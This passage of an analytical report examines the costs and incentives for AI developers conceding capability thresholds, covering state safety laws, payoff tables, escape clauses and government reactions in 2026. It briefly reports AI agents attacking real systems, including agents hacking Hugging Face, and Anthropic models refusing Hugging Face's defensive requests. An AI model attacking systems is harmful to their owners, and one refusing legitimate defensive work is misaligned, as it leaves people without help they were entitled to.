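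Published summaries are limited because the company writes them and can redact material to protect trade secrets or security. It has to keep the full text for five years, so an investigator with a subpoena may eventually see the redacted material.

Illinois will give auditors earlier access. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden identify it as the first state to require an annual independent audit, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the engrossed bill, the auditor:

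- sees unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes under the act, and other records it reasonably needs;
- has no financial interest in the developer, which cannot make payment depend on the result;
- describes any material departure from the act's requirements and the reasons for it.

The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor might notice that staff skipped a promised test or dismissed a result without the review the framework requires. But the audit covers compliance with the law, so an auditor could approve a vague framework as long as the developer followed it.

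Employees can expose a doubtful finding sooner. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, California extended whistleblower protection to people in the industry. Lawmakers removed contractors from that protection. The Illinois bill protects staff responsible for safety risks who tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. It also requires an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who complained and reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. A board that receives such a complaint about a below-threshold finding can no longer rely only on management's account of the evidence.

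New York does the most to discourage vague frameworks. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" thresholds and safeguards, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York can also fine a developer for publishing a document that doesn't comply. It is unclear how much detail is enough, and the state's new AI office, which can write rules under the act, may have to decide.

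These checks work best when someone is hiding strong evidence. They help much less when a model falls in the zone of ambiguity, where a developer can publish every result, follow every promised step, and still conclude in good faith that the model is below the threshold. Legal exposure could then decide a close case, especially if the company has promised safeguards that it hasn't finished building.

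An auditor can look for pressure against conceding the threshold by listing every safeguard the framework attaches to it and checking which were ready on the day of the finding. If any were missing, conceding the threshold would have put the company in breach or forced it to delay the release, and the auditor should ask whether the people making the finding knew that.

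## Estimating the loss to rivals that concede nothing

Safeguards that follow from a concession burden only the developer that concedes, whereas legal duties based on revenue or computing power burden all large developers about equally. Rivals that concede nothing can therefore sell a cheaper, faster or less restricted product. Much of the safeguards' benefit also goes to people and companies that contribute nothing to them. If a misuse classifier stops a terrorist attack, it protects the public and spares rivals the emergency laws and frightened customers that might have followed.

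### Customers, staff and lead

If a classifier keeps blocking a security firm's requests, the firm can take its contract elsewhere. The earlier estimates for refusals and delay already include the profit lost when customers leave, so an auditor shouldn't count it again here. But when those customers go to a rival, the rival gains money to spend on its next model, and the developer may fall further behind later.

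Conceding a threshold could make a developer more or less attractive to staff. Some researchers may prefer a company where they can use the strongest model freely and release their work sooner. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the claim. A company could check the effect on staff by comparing resignations and rejected job offers before and after a concession.

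The research lead is probably the largest item. Engineers use the current model to build the next one, so restrictions on internal use slow both. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. How much lead a developer loses also depends on its rivals:

lead lost = days the concession costs the developer − days its rivals lose over the same period

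This affects the earlier formula for the cost of delay. A developer whose whole schedule slipped by 27 days recovered almost all its profit, but only because no competitor overtook it. If rivals keep to their dates, the developer spends 27 days of each cycle selling an older model against a newer one, and permanently loses much of the profit from those days.

Rivals sometimes concede soon after. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, and OpenAI made a precautionary concession in biology eight weeks later. Both companies now run classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, so a customer who leaves one over blocked requests may meet similar blocks at the other. Conceding a threshold that no rival has conceded is likely to cost more.

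### A payoff table for two developers

Suppose two developers of equal size, A and B, each have a model that has reached the same capability threshold. For each developer that concedes:

- safeguards cost it $100 million;
- another $60 million of its profit moves to the rival, unless the rival concedes too;
- expected harm to the world falls by $1 billion, and each developer gets $80 million of that benefit because a disaster would hurt the whole industry.

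The table shows how each developer does, in millions of dollars, compared with neither conceding.

| | B concedes | B does not concede |
|---|---|---|
| **A concedes** | A +60, B +60 | A −80, B +140 |
| **A does not concede** | A +140, B −80 | A 0, B 0 |

If B doesn't concede, A loses $80 million by conceding (80 − 100 − 60). If B concedes, A makes $60 million by conceding too, but $140 million by holding out. Each therefore does better by holding out, whatever the other does. So both hold out and make nothing, although each would have made $60 million if both had conceded.

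Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios used the term when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back an international way to slow AI development. The signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

The outcome is worse for the public than for the developers. If A concedes alone, it loses $80 million, but the world as a whole gains $900 million, which is $1 billion in avoided harm minus $100 million for safeguards. The $60 million is a transfer, so it doesn't affect the total.

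### When conceding becomes worthwhile

In this example a developer gains by conceding only if:

its own share of the safety benefit > cost of safeguards + profit that moves to the rival

At the start, that is $80 million against $160 million. Changing any one of three numbers can reverse the result.

| Change | A's result if it concedes alone | A's result if neither concedes | Conceding pays when |
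|---|---|---|---|
| None | −80 | 0 | n/a |
| Safeguards cost $10 million | +10 | 0 | Safeguards cost less than $20 million |
| Not conceding brings an expected $90 million in liability | −80 | −90 | Expected liability exceeds $80 million |
| Customers who value safety move $30 million of profit to the developer that concedes | +10 | 0 | More than $20 million moves that way |

Each change also makes conceding the better choice for A when B concedes.

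Developers can realistically reduce the resources that safeguards require for some thresholds. Anthropic cut the extra computing for its classifiers from about 24% to about 1% in a year. Nobody has found a comparable reduction for security against state attackers.

A 10% chance of a $900 million judgment would produce the $90 million in expected liability. California's fine of $1 million per violation would have almost no effect, even if the developer were certain to pay it. The liability also has to apply to any dangerous model without safeguards, however the developer classified it. The state laws mostly enforce promises that take effect when a developer concedes a threshold, so their penalties add to the cost of conceding and discourage it.

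A developer might also concede in the hope that its rival will follow. If the rival follows, A gains $60 million, and if not, A loses $80 million. With *q* as the chance that B follows:

60*q* − 80(1 − *q*) > 0, so *q* has to be above about 57%

Amodei calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the company in the lead. Other developers adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and Anthropic says some have since added similar classifiers for biological weapons. Those measures are a small burden compared with a long pause, so they are weak evidence that rivals would pause too.

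### Anthropic's case for version 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic used a collective action argument to justify version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's own summary of version 2.2 had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 dropped the language that implied a pause.

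Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had met the ASL-3 requirements on its own, at a cost it considered reasonable. It doubted that it could do the same at higher levels, where its policy might require protection against the most capable states. It had hoped that governments would help by then, but found that they had moved towards promoting competitiveness and growth. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

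It divided its safeguards into two lists instead. The first contains what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the second what it thinks every leading developer should do. The April 2026 version sets them side by side:

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
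| Helping expert teams to make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses; propose ways to detect such threats early | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security around RAND's SL4 |
| Automating AI research | Ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour | Security around SL4, and controls that even the chief executive can't get around |

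The rewrite greatly reduced what Anthropic might have to pay for a top-level concession. Under the old policy, conceding that a model dramatically accelerated AI research could have forced a stop like the two-year one estimated earlier to cost $3.65 billion. Under the new policy, the same concession leads mainly to projects Anthropic has already planned, so the added cost of conceding could be quite small. This makes it less expensive for Anthropic to report its findings honestly, but the new policy also guarantees less protection when it does.

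### Rivals that would welcome a pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would rather concede together than not at all and so would benefit from an enforceable agreement. He doubts that every AI developer has that preference. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity.

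Suppose B in the payoff table expects only $10 million from each concession instead of $80 million, perhaps because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. B now gains $70 million if A concedes alone, nothing if neither concedes, and loses $80 million if both do. B would therefore refuse an agreement even if A were certain to keep it. Promises and goodwill from A can't change that, but a law that applied to both companies could, if the penalty were large enough.

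Karnofsky named no companies, and some later evidence suggests that the largest ones would prefer not to race. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" within hours of its publication, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called pacing development "in everyone's interest". But endorsing a letter requires almost no sacrifice, and the argument holds if even one capable rival would rather race.

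Another argument for continuing is that stopping could make disaster more likely. A commenter on a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, imagines that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. If Anthropic alone stopped, the chance would fall by 20 percentage points. But every developer can believe it is the careful one and use the same argument to continue. The argument also assumes that the developer gives up the race entirely, whereas most concessions so far have delayed developers by weeks.

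### Was it a broken promise?

Critics of version 3.0 accused Anthropic of breaking a promise that people had relied on, in some cases when choosing where to work. The old policy did allow the company to relax its safeguards if rivals lacked comparable ones. But that clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was, as GovAI observes. Readers who missed the footnote have a fair complaint about the impression the company gave, even if the text technically allowed the change.

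Critics also feared that version 3.0 would give other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. Many of those companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they could now point out that even Anthropic considered some commitments unrealistic. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 doesn't fit that prediction well, but the July security incident had given OpenAI other reasons to be careful. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how companies behave when there hasn't been a recent incident.

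The two researchers who wrote GovAI's assessment, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, started out rather negative and became more positive. They thought that dropping the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. This worried them less than it worried others, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They saw three choices:

- Keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind.
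- Keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt the company to argue that its model added little risk.
- Drop it, explain why, and publish more about the risks.

They preferred the third, but their approval depended on how Anthropic carried out the new policy and what other companies did next. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing very capable models. If the problem really is collective action, they argued, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay goes some way towards this by proposing a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development.

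### Escape clauses

An escape clause limits how much a developer can lose to a rival that concedes nothing. The main developers' clauses differ considerably. The entries below for OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe the companies' 2025 frameworks, so an auditor should check the version in force on the day of a finding.

| Policy | What allows weaker safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | Narrow circumstances |
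| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic makes a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The costliest safeguards are only recommendations, so it needs no exemption from them | The board and an oversight trust must approve if the decision relies heavily on risks from other developers |
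| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI confirms that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully; OpenAI admits the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | The clause sets none |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the 2025 texts. It requires evidence about a rival's actual system, so OpenAI could lose customers for some time before it could use the clause. OpenAI would also have to remain more careful than the rival, so some of the competitive disadvantage would continue. Google DeepMind's wording lets the company judge when the rest of the industry has done too little.

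Anthropic has turned its old clause around. Before, it started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. Now it starts with weaker ones and promises to raise them in certain cases. The July 2026 policy has three such promises:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in "highly capable" models, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
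- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The "highly capable" standard is demanding, covering only models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress. A single careless rival can also keep both promises to delay from applying. If four companies had such models within a few months of each other and only three had excellent safeguards, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not every competitor would be safe. However, Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any case (Anthropic's policy page).

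An escape clause also helps auditors judge a finding, because it lets a developer concede that its model has reached a threshold and then openly relax the safeguards because of a rival. If managers privately worried about competition and then found that the model was below the threshold, an auditor should ask why they didn't use the clause. Using it would probably not breach SB 53, since a company that follows a published exception is still following its framework.

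### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. Users can remove any safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. According to Axios, Chinese open-weight models were catching up with American ones in July 2026, and US companies and officials feared that slowing down unilaterally would give China the lead.

An open-weight model with the same dangerous capability makes a closed model's safeguards less valuable, since a determined attacker can use the open one instead. Blocked customers can also switch to it. Both effects begin only once the open model has caught up. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a safeguard would otherwise prevent $1 billion of harm spread evenly over two years, it would prevent only $250 million to $500 million with a lead of 6 to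 12 months.

That is still far more than the $100 million the safeguards cost in the example, so the public still has good reason to want them. But the developer's 8% share of the benefit falls from $80 million to between $20 million and $40 million, which gives it even less reason to pay for them alone.

Even a temporary lead can be valuable, especially in cybersecurity. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool, and those repairs would still protect them after an open-weight model arrived. Biological defences take longer to build, so a lead of a few months probably helps less against biological threats.

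Open-weight models are a reason to reconsider a safeguard, but they don't affect whether a developer's own model has reached a threshold unless its framework measures risk against tools available today. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, so a newer open model that can already help a novice build a weapon doesn't lower the score of OpenAI's own model. With a fixed baseline like this, a company that cites open-weight rivals to justify a below-threshold finding has confused that finding with the decision about safeguards.

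### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had slowed its own work. News reports differed on what it had delayed. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described a delay in training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay in release, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general releases.

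Amodei's essay describes three separate delays:

- **Training:** Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.
- **Release:** It "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which pushed back some launches.
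- **Internal use:** It delayed full use of one frontier model inside the company while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The six weeks therefore apply to pretraining. The release pause is more relevant to the cost of conceding, because Anthropic held back finished products for lack of a safeguard. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei doesn't say how many products the company held back or how much income it gave up.

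It is unclear whether a capability finding caused any of this. Amodei attributed the training delay to a higher standard that Anthropic had recently set for its next generation of models, and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had also activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy that month, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site. If that involved conceding a threshold, the concession might have caused some of the delay. An auditor would need the dates of both decisions and the reasons recorded at the time.

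Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. If the next model came out six weeks late and rivals kept to their schedules, the delay would cost the developer up to $210 million, at the $5 million a day used earlier.

Anthropic may have lost less than that. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Knowing how it had planned to use its computers in November and December would settle the matter. But it also accepted other burdens. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects that included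 alignment. It will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better ones. For a company that trains such a model every 75 days, the wait takes up almost a fifth of the time before the next one.

The episode weakens the claim that no developer can slow down alone without falling too far behind. None of the promises to delay in Anthropic's policy clearly required this delay, since Amodei describes a close race. But six weeks is far shorter than the pause of a year or more that the old policy might have required, and Anthropic was in an unusually good position to accept a delay. It had the leading public model, and its closest rival, OpenAI, had just lost time too. OpenAI had delayed training in September, and its replacement for the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra arrived two to six weeks late. Anthropic therefore lost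 roughly zero to four weeks relative to OpenAI, and the full six relative to any company that hadn't slowed down.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day with an essay that echoed Amodei's concerns and proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. Under these proposals everyone would slow down together, as one would expect from the payoff table if a company fears losing ground. Neither Lotz nor Johnson reported that OpenAI or any other rival had matched the delay. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if its safety and security work was not good enough by January. Another six weeks would use up most of a three-month lead.

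## Estimating how customers, investors and governments will react

When a developer concedes a capability threshold, outsiders learn that its model is both dangerous and powerful. A bank may want such a model to find flaws in its own software before criminals do, while an official responsible for protecting the banking system may want to keep it off the market. Outside reactions can therefore be a net gain for the developer, unlike spending on classifiers or security.

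### Why buyers distrust a silent seller

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, a company gains nothing by hiding bad news about its products, because buyers assume the worst of any company that stays silent.

Suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each company knows the value of its own product and can either prove it or say nothing, but it cannot lie. If every company said nothing, buyers would pay the average, 50. Every company whose product is worth more than 50 would then do better to prove it. Buyers would realise that the remaining products are worth 25 on average and pay only that. Companies with products worth between 25 and 50 would then prove their value too, buyers would pay only 12.5 for the rest, and so on until every company except the very worst had disclosed.

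In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure. If proving its value costs a company 10, a company worth 15 is left with 5 and does better by staying silent. A company worth 20 gets 10 either way, since disclosing leaves it with 20 − 10 and buyers value silent companies at their average, which is 10. Every company worth less than 20 stays silent, and buyers can't tell one worth 19 from one worth 1.

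Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence also survives when buyers are unsure whether the company knows anything. Suppose a quarter of companies have no idea what their product is worth and can't prove their ignorance. Informed companies worth less than about 33 can then hide among them. They make up another quarter of all companies and are worth about 16.7 on average, so the price of a silent company's product is:

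(25% × 50 + 25% × 16.7) ÷ 50% ≈ 33

### How well the theory fits capability findings

A developer's audiences disagree about what counts as good news, whereas Grossman and Milgrom assumed that everyone agrees. A security firm shopping for a model wants strong hacking ability, so a developer that says nothing about it looks weak. Regulators see the same ability as bad news and will take the developer's silence as a sign of danger. Both audiences will see any result the developer publishes.

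Verrecchia's condition clearly applies, because conceding a threshold brings the cost of the safeguards, and detailed results may also help attackers and rivals. The safeguards cost about the same however far a model is over the threshold, but a model that is barely over impresses fewer customers, so its developer has the most to gain from keeping quiet. A few new contracts could make up for a concession that costs $10 million, but no plausible rise in enthusiasm would make up for stopping development for two years.

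Dye's condition applies better to biology than to hacking. From outside, a developer that never ran a laboratory study of weapon-making looks the same as one that ran it and disliked the result. Such studies take months, so "we don't know yet" is a believable answer. It is less believable for hacking, because OpenAI needed only several days of tests to decide that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could narrow the gap between what a developer knows and what outsiders know, because they can find out which tests the staff ran.

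The assumption that companies cannot lie is harder to apply. Reporting a false test score is risky because an outsider with access to the model can rerun the test. But deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold takes judgment, and nobody can check that judgment in the same way.

### What governments did

On 7 April 2026, the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest US banks to an urgent meeting about it. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that the Bank of Canada held a similar meeting three days later. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out", which would mean that Anthropic no longer fully controlled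 the release date.

Some government agencies sought access to Mythos even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", as reported in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon had applied the label after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By May the White House was moving towards a reconciliation because it considered the models too powerful to ignore, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The costs of the Pentagon dispute don't belong in the estimate, because the dispute began before Mythos and had a different cause, but the move towards reconciliation should probably be counted as a gain.

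The White House also restricted Anthropic's sales. It opposed a plan to expand access to Mythos by about 70 companies, to roughly 120 in total, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic replied that it had enough computing power.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that lets developers submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described the scheme as voluntary and quoted a clause that rules out using it to create mandatory licensing. On 1 June, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land (2026).

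The most damaging reaction came on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The company understood that officials had heard of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. By its account, the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

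Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June. At the $5 million a day used earlier, 18 days would cost $90 million. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

It is unclear how much of that $90 million resulted from Anthropic's own warnings. If other models could find the same flaws, the government may have singled out Fable 5 because of its reputation for danger, or simply because officials had been fighting Anthropic for months. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High in cybersecurity, so a developer apparently can't count on avoiding government restrictions by staying out of the top category.

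The documented government reaction to Astra was milder. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the US government was among the first testers with full access to the model's hacking functions. Members of Congress were pushing an "AI kill switch" bill that August, but AI agents from several companies had recently attacked real systems, so Astra explains little of that push.

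### What customers did

The Mythos announcement attracted more organisations than Anthropic could serve. Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase were among the first partners, and the 70 companies in the blocked expansion are a rough measure of unmet demand. How much any of them would have paid is not public.

OpenAI had a direct commercial interest in being known for cybersecurity. Forlini reported that the company considers sales of defensive tools an essential revenue stream and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. A Critical finding comes close to describing what customers for those tools want to buy. Demand for Astra exceeded OpenAI's capacity after the launch, but most subscribers probably wanted a better general model and had little interest in exploits.

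Some customers disliked the data retention that came with the warning. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that this carried "real costs for us with customers". Companies with strict confidentiality rules may be unable to accept this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with several unpopular models and the quality of Astra. This is one commentator's interpretation, and nobody has published a breakdown of how much each factor contributed.

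A developer can also lose a customer its powerful model attracted if the model then refuses to help. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence. The models refused, Forlini reported, and Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model. Safeguards cause losses like this one and those from data retention. An estimate that already counts these losses under safeguards should leave them out here and count only customers gained or lost because of the announcement itself.

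Amodei says that responsible practices sometimes attract customers as well as recruits, and that Anthropic has many times given up revenue for its mission. He gives no figures for either.

### What investors did

Anthropic was a private company in April, so it had no share price that could move on the news, but it raised money shortly before and after. The February figures come from Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). The May valuation comes from *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (Nolan, 2026), and the May revenue comes from the company's own announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

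| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $380 billion | $965 billion |
| Run-rate revenue | $14 billion | $47 billion |
| Valuation ÷ revenue | 27 | 21 |

Anthropic's valuation rose by more than 150% in three and a half months, but its revenue rose faster, so investors paid less for each dollar of revenue than they had before the Mythos announcement. That weakens the case for crediting Mythos with the rise, though this ratio often falls as a company grows, so Mythos may still have helped. The figures show only that withholding a model as too dangerous did not stop Anthropic from raising $65 billion seven weeks later. In April, Fortune (2026) had suggested that withholding Mythos could even benefit a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

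Other companies' share prices moved a lot. Shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell 7% and 6% in one day in March, after the first press report about Mythos. When Anthropic named both as partners in April, they gained 6.2% and almost 5%, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported that software and security shares then dropped sharply again that Thursday. A CRN commentary, *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won’t ‘Reshape Cybersecurity’*, considered the selling an overreaction, because most of what security vendors do has little to do with finding vulnerabilities. These prices reflect what investors expected Mythos to do to other companies, so they can't be used to estimate the reaction to Anthropic.

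Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares, lists many possible losses. The company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its position on safety could bring political backlash or disproportionate regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Lawyers write such lists partly to protect a company from later lawsuits, so the inclusion of a loss is weak evidence that anyone expects it.

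Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic expects investors to dislike a message that it gives more freely to governments. In *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Morningstar advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. Investors who follow that advice will care more about how the safeguards affect releases and earnings than about the company conceding a threshold.

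### Is it all marketing?

One Trump administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" over its Mythos model, and told Axios that the company was successfully using it to find "friendly ears in the government". Sceptics of such warnings can also point to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 because people might use it to write convincing fakes, but released in full later that year.

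The usual reply to the charge that Anthropic only wanted publicity is that it gave up weeks of sales, when it could have issued the warning and sold the model anyway. This is a good reply if Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve everyone. The White House suggested it didn't, in which case holding the model back cost it little in sales.

Evidence that others can check is a better answer. OpenAI reported that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test, and said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers, who can check whether the flaws are real. A developer that warns about biological weapons can't offer the public similar evidence without spreading dangerous information.

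A developer's warning about its model can be true and also be good advertising. If developers profit from sounding dangerous, one that finds its model below the cybersecurity threshold has passed up some free publicity, which makes the finding a little more believable.

Critics also accuse established companies of exaggerating danger to get rules that smaller competitors can't afford. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. A $20 million compliance programme, for example, would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales, but 20% at a start-up with $100 million.

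So far the rules haven't turned out that way. The heaviest state duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Sacks himself helped get the clause against mandatory licensing into the June order, and ten days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. The accusation is stronger against Anthropic's proposal to let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. A company with a large legal department would get through that process more easily than a start-up.

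### Crying wolf

Karnofsky expects that if a developer slows down alone while its model is still in the zone of ambiguity, most people will think it is raising a false alarm. He does not rule out a future pause meant to warn people, but he thinks it would depend heavily on the evidence and the politics at the time.

Effective safeguards make it harder to tell whether a concession was right, because if they stop every attack, the public sees the same outcome as it would if the model were harmless. Suppose a developer makes four precautionary concessions, each with an independent 30% chance of being right. The chance that at least one was right is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴), yet the public may see four warnings and no disaster. Officials could then pay less attention to a fifth warning.

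The worry applies mainly to biology, because in cybersecurity working exploits are persuasive without a catastrophe. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed finding on Astra in 25 days, and the Mythos warnings brought bank chiefs to the Treasury within the week.

### Gain or cost?

Three facts about a developer go a long way towards settling the sign.

| | Points towards a gain | Points towards a cost |
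|---|---|---|
| Who buys the model? | Banks, security firms and agencies that need the capability for defence | Customers with no use for it, or with strict rules on data and suppliers |
| Which capability? | Hacking, which defenders will pay for and can verify | Biological weapons, where few customers want the dangerous part |
| Is it the first concession of its kind? | No, if officials already know how to respond; yes, if buyers are looking for the most capable model | Yes, if officials might improvise a ban; no, if buyers have stopped noticing |

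The first developer to concede a threshold faces a larger and less predictable reaction, which may be favorable or hostile. Mythos brought Anthropic powerful new allies, but within about two months it also led to an order that took the company's best models offline.

A hypothetical developer expects a cybersecurity concession to bring 30 contracts, each worth $2 million in profit, and to lose it $5 million from nervous customers. It also sees a 10% chance of an 18-day government suspension that would cost $90 million:

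(30 × $2 million) − $5 million − (10% × $90 million) = $46 million gain

For a biology concession, the same developer expects two contracts, $10 million in lost customers and the same risk of suspension, so conceding would cost it $15 million. The cybersecurity concession would remain profitable until the chance of suspension passed about 61%, far higher than the record since April would justify for a typical developer. A company already in a public fight with its government might reasonably assume a much higher chance than 10%.

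## Adding up the cost for a hypothetical developer

The company in this estimate and its figures are invented, because no real developer has published enough to price a whole concession. The company has $40 billion in annual revenue and spends $16 billion a year on inference, the computing that produces answers for customers. It expects a new model to add $10 billion a year in revenue. Shortly before launch, its staff find that the model has reached the threshold for biological weapons. If the company concedes this, it will have to run a misuse classifier on all its traffic, launch four weeks late and spend an extra $0.3 billion on security in the first year.

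The inputs are roughly in line with Anthropic's accounts. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives figures in its profile *Anthropic* that imply revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts revenue for the third quarter alone at $17 billion. Sacra's figures imply that computing and infrastructure took 58% of that. This share covers more than serving customers, so 40% for inference alone is plausible, though still a guess.

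### The first total

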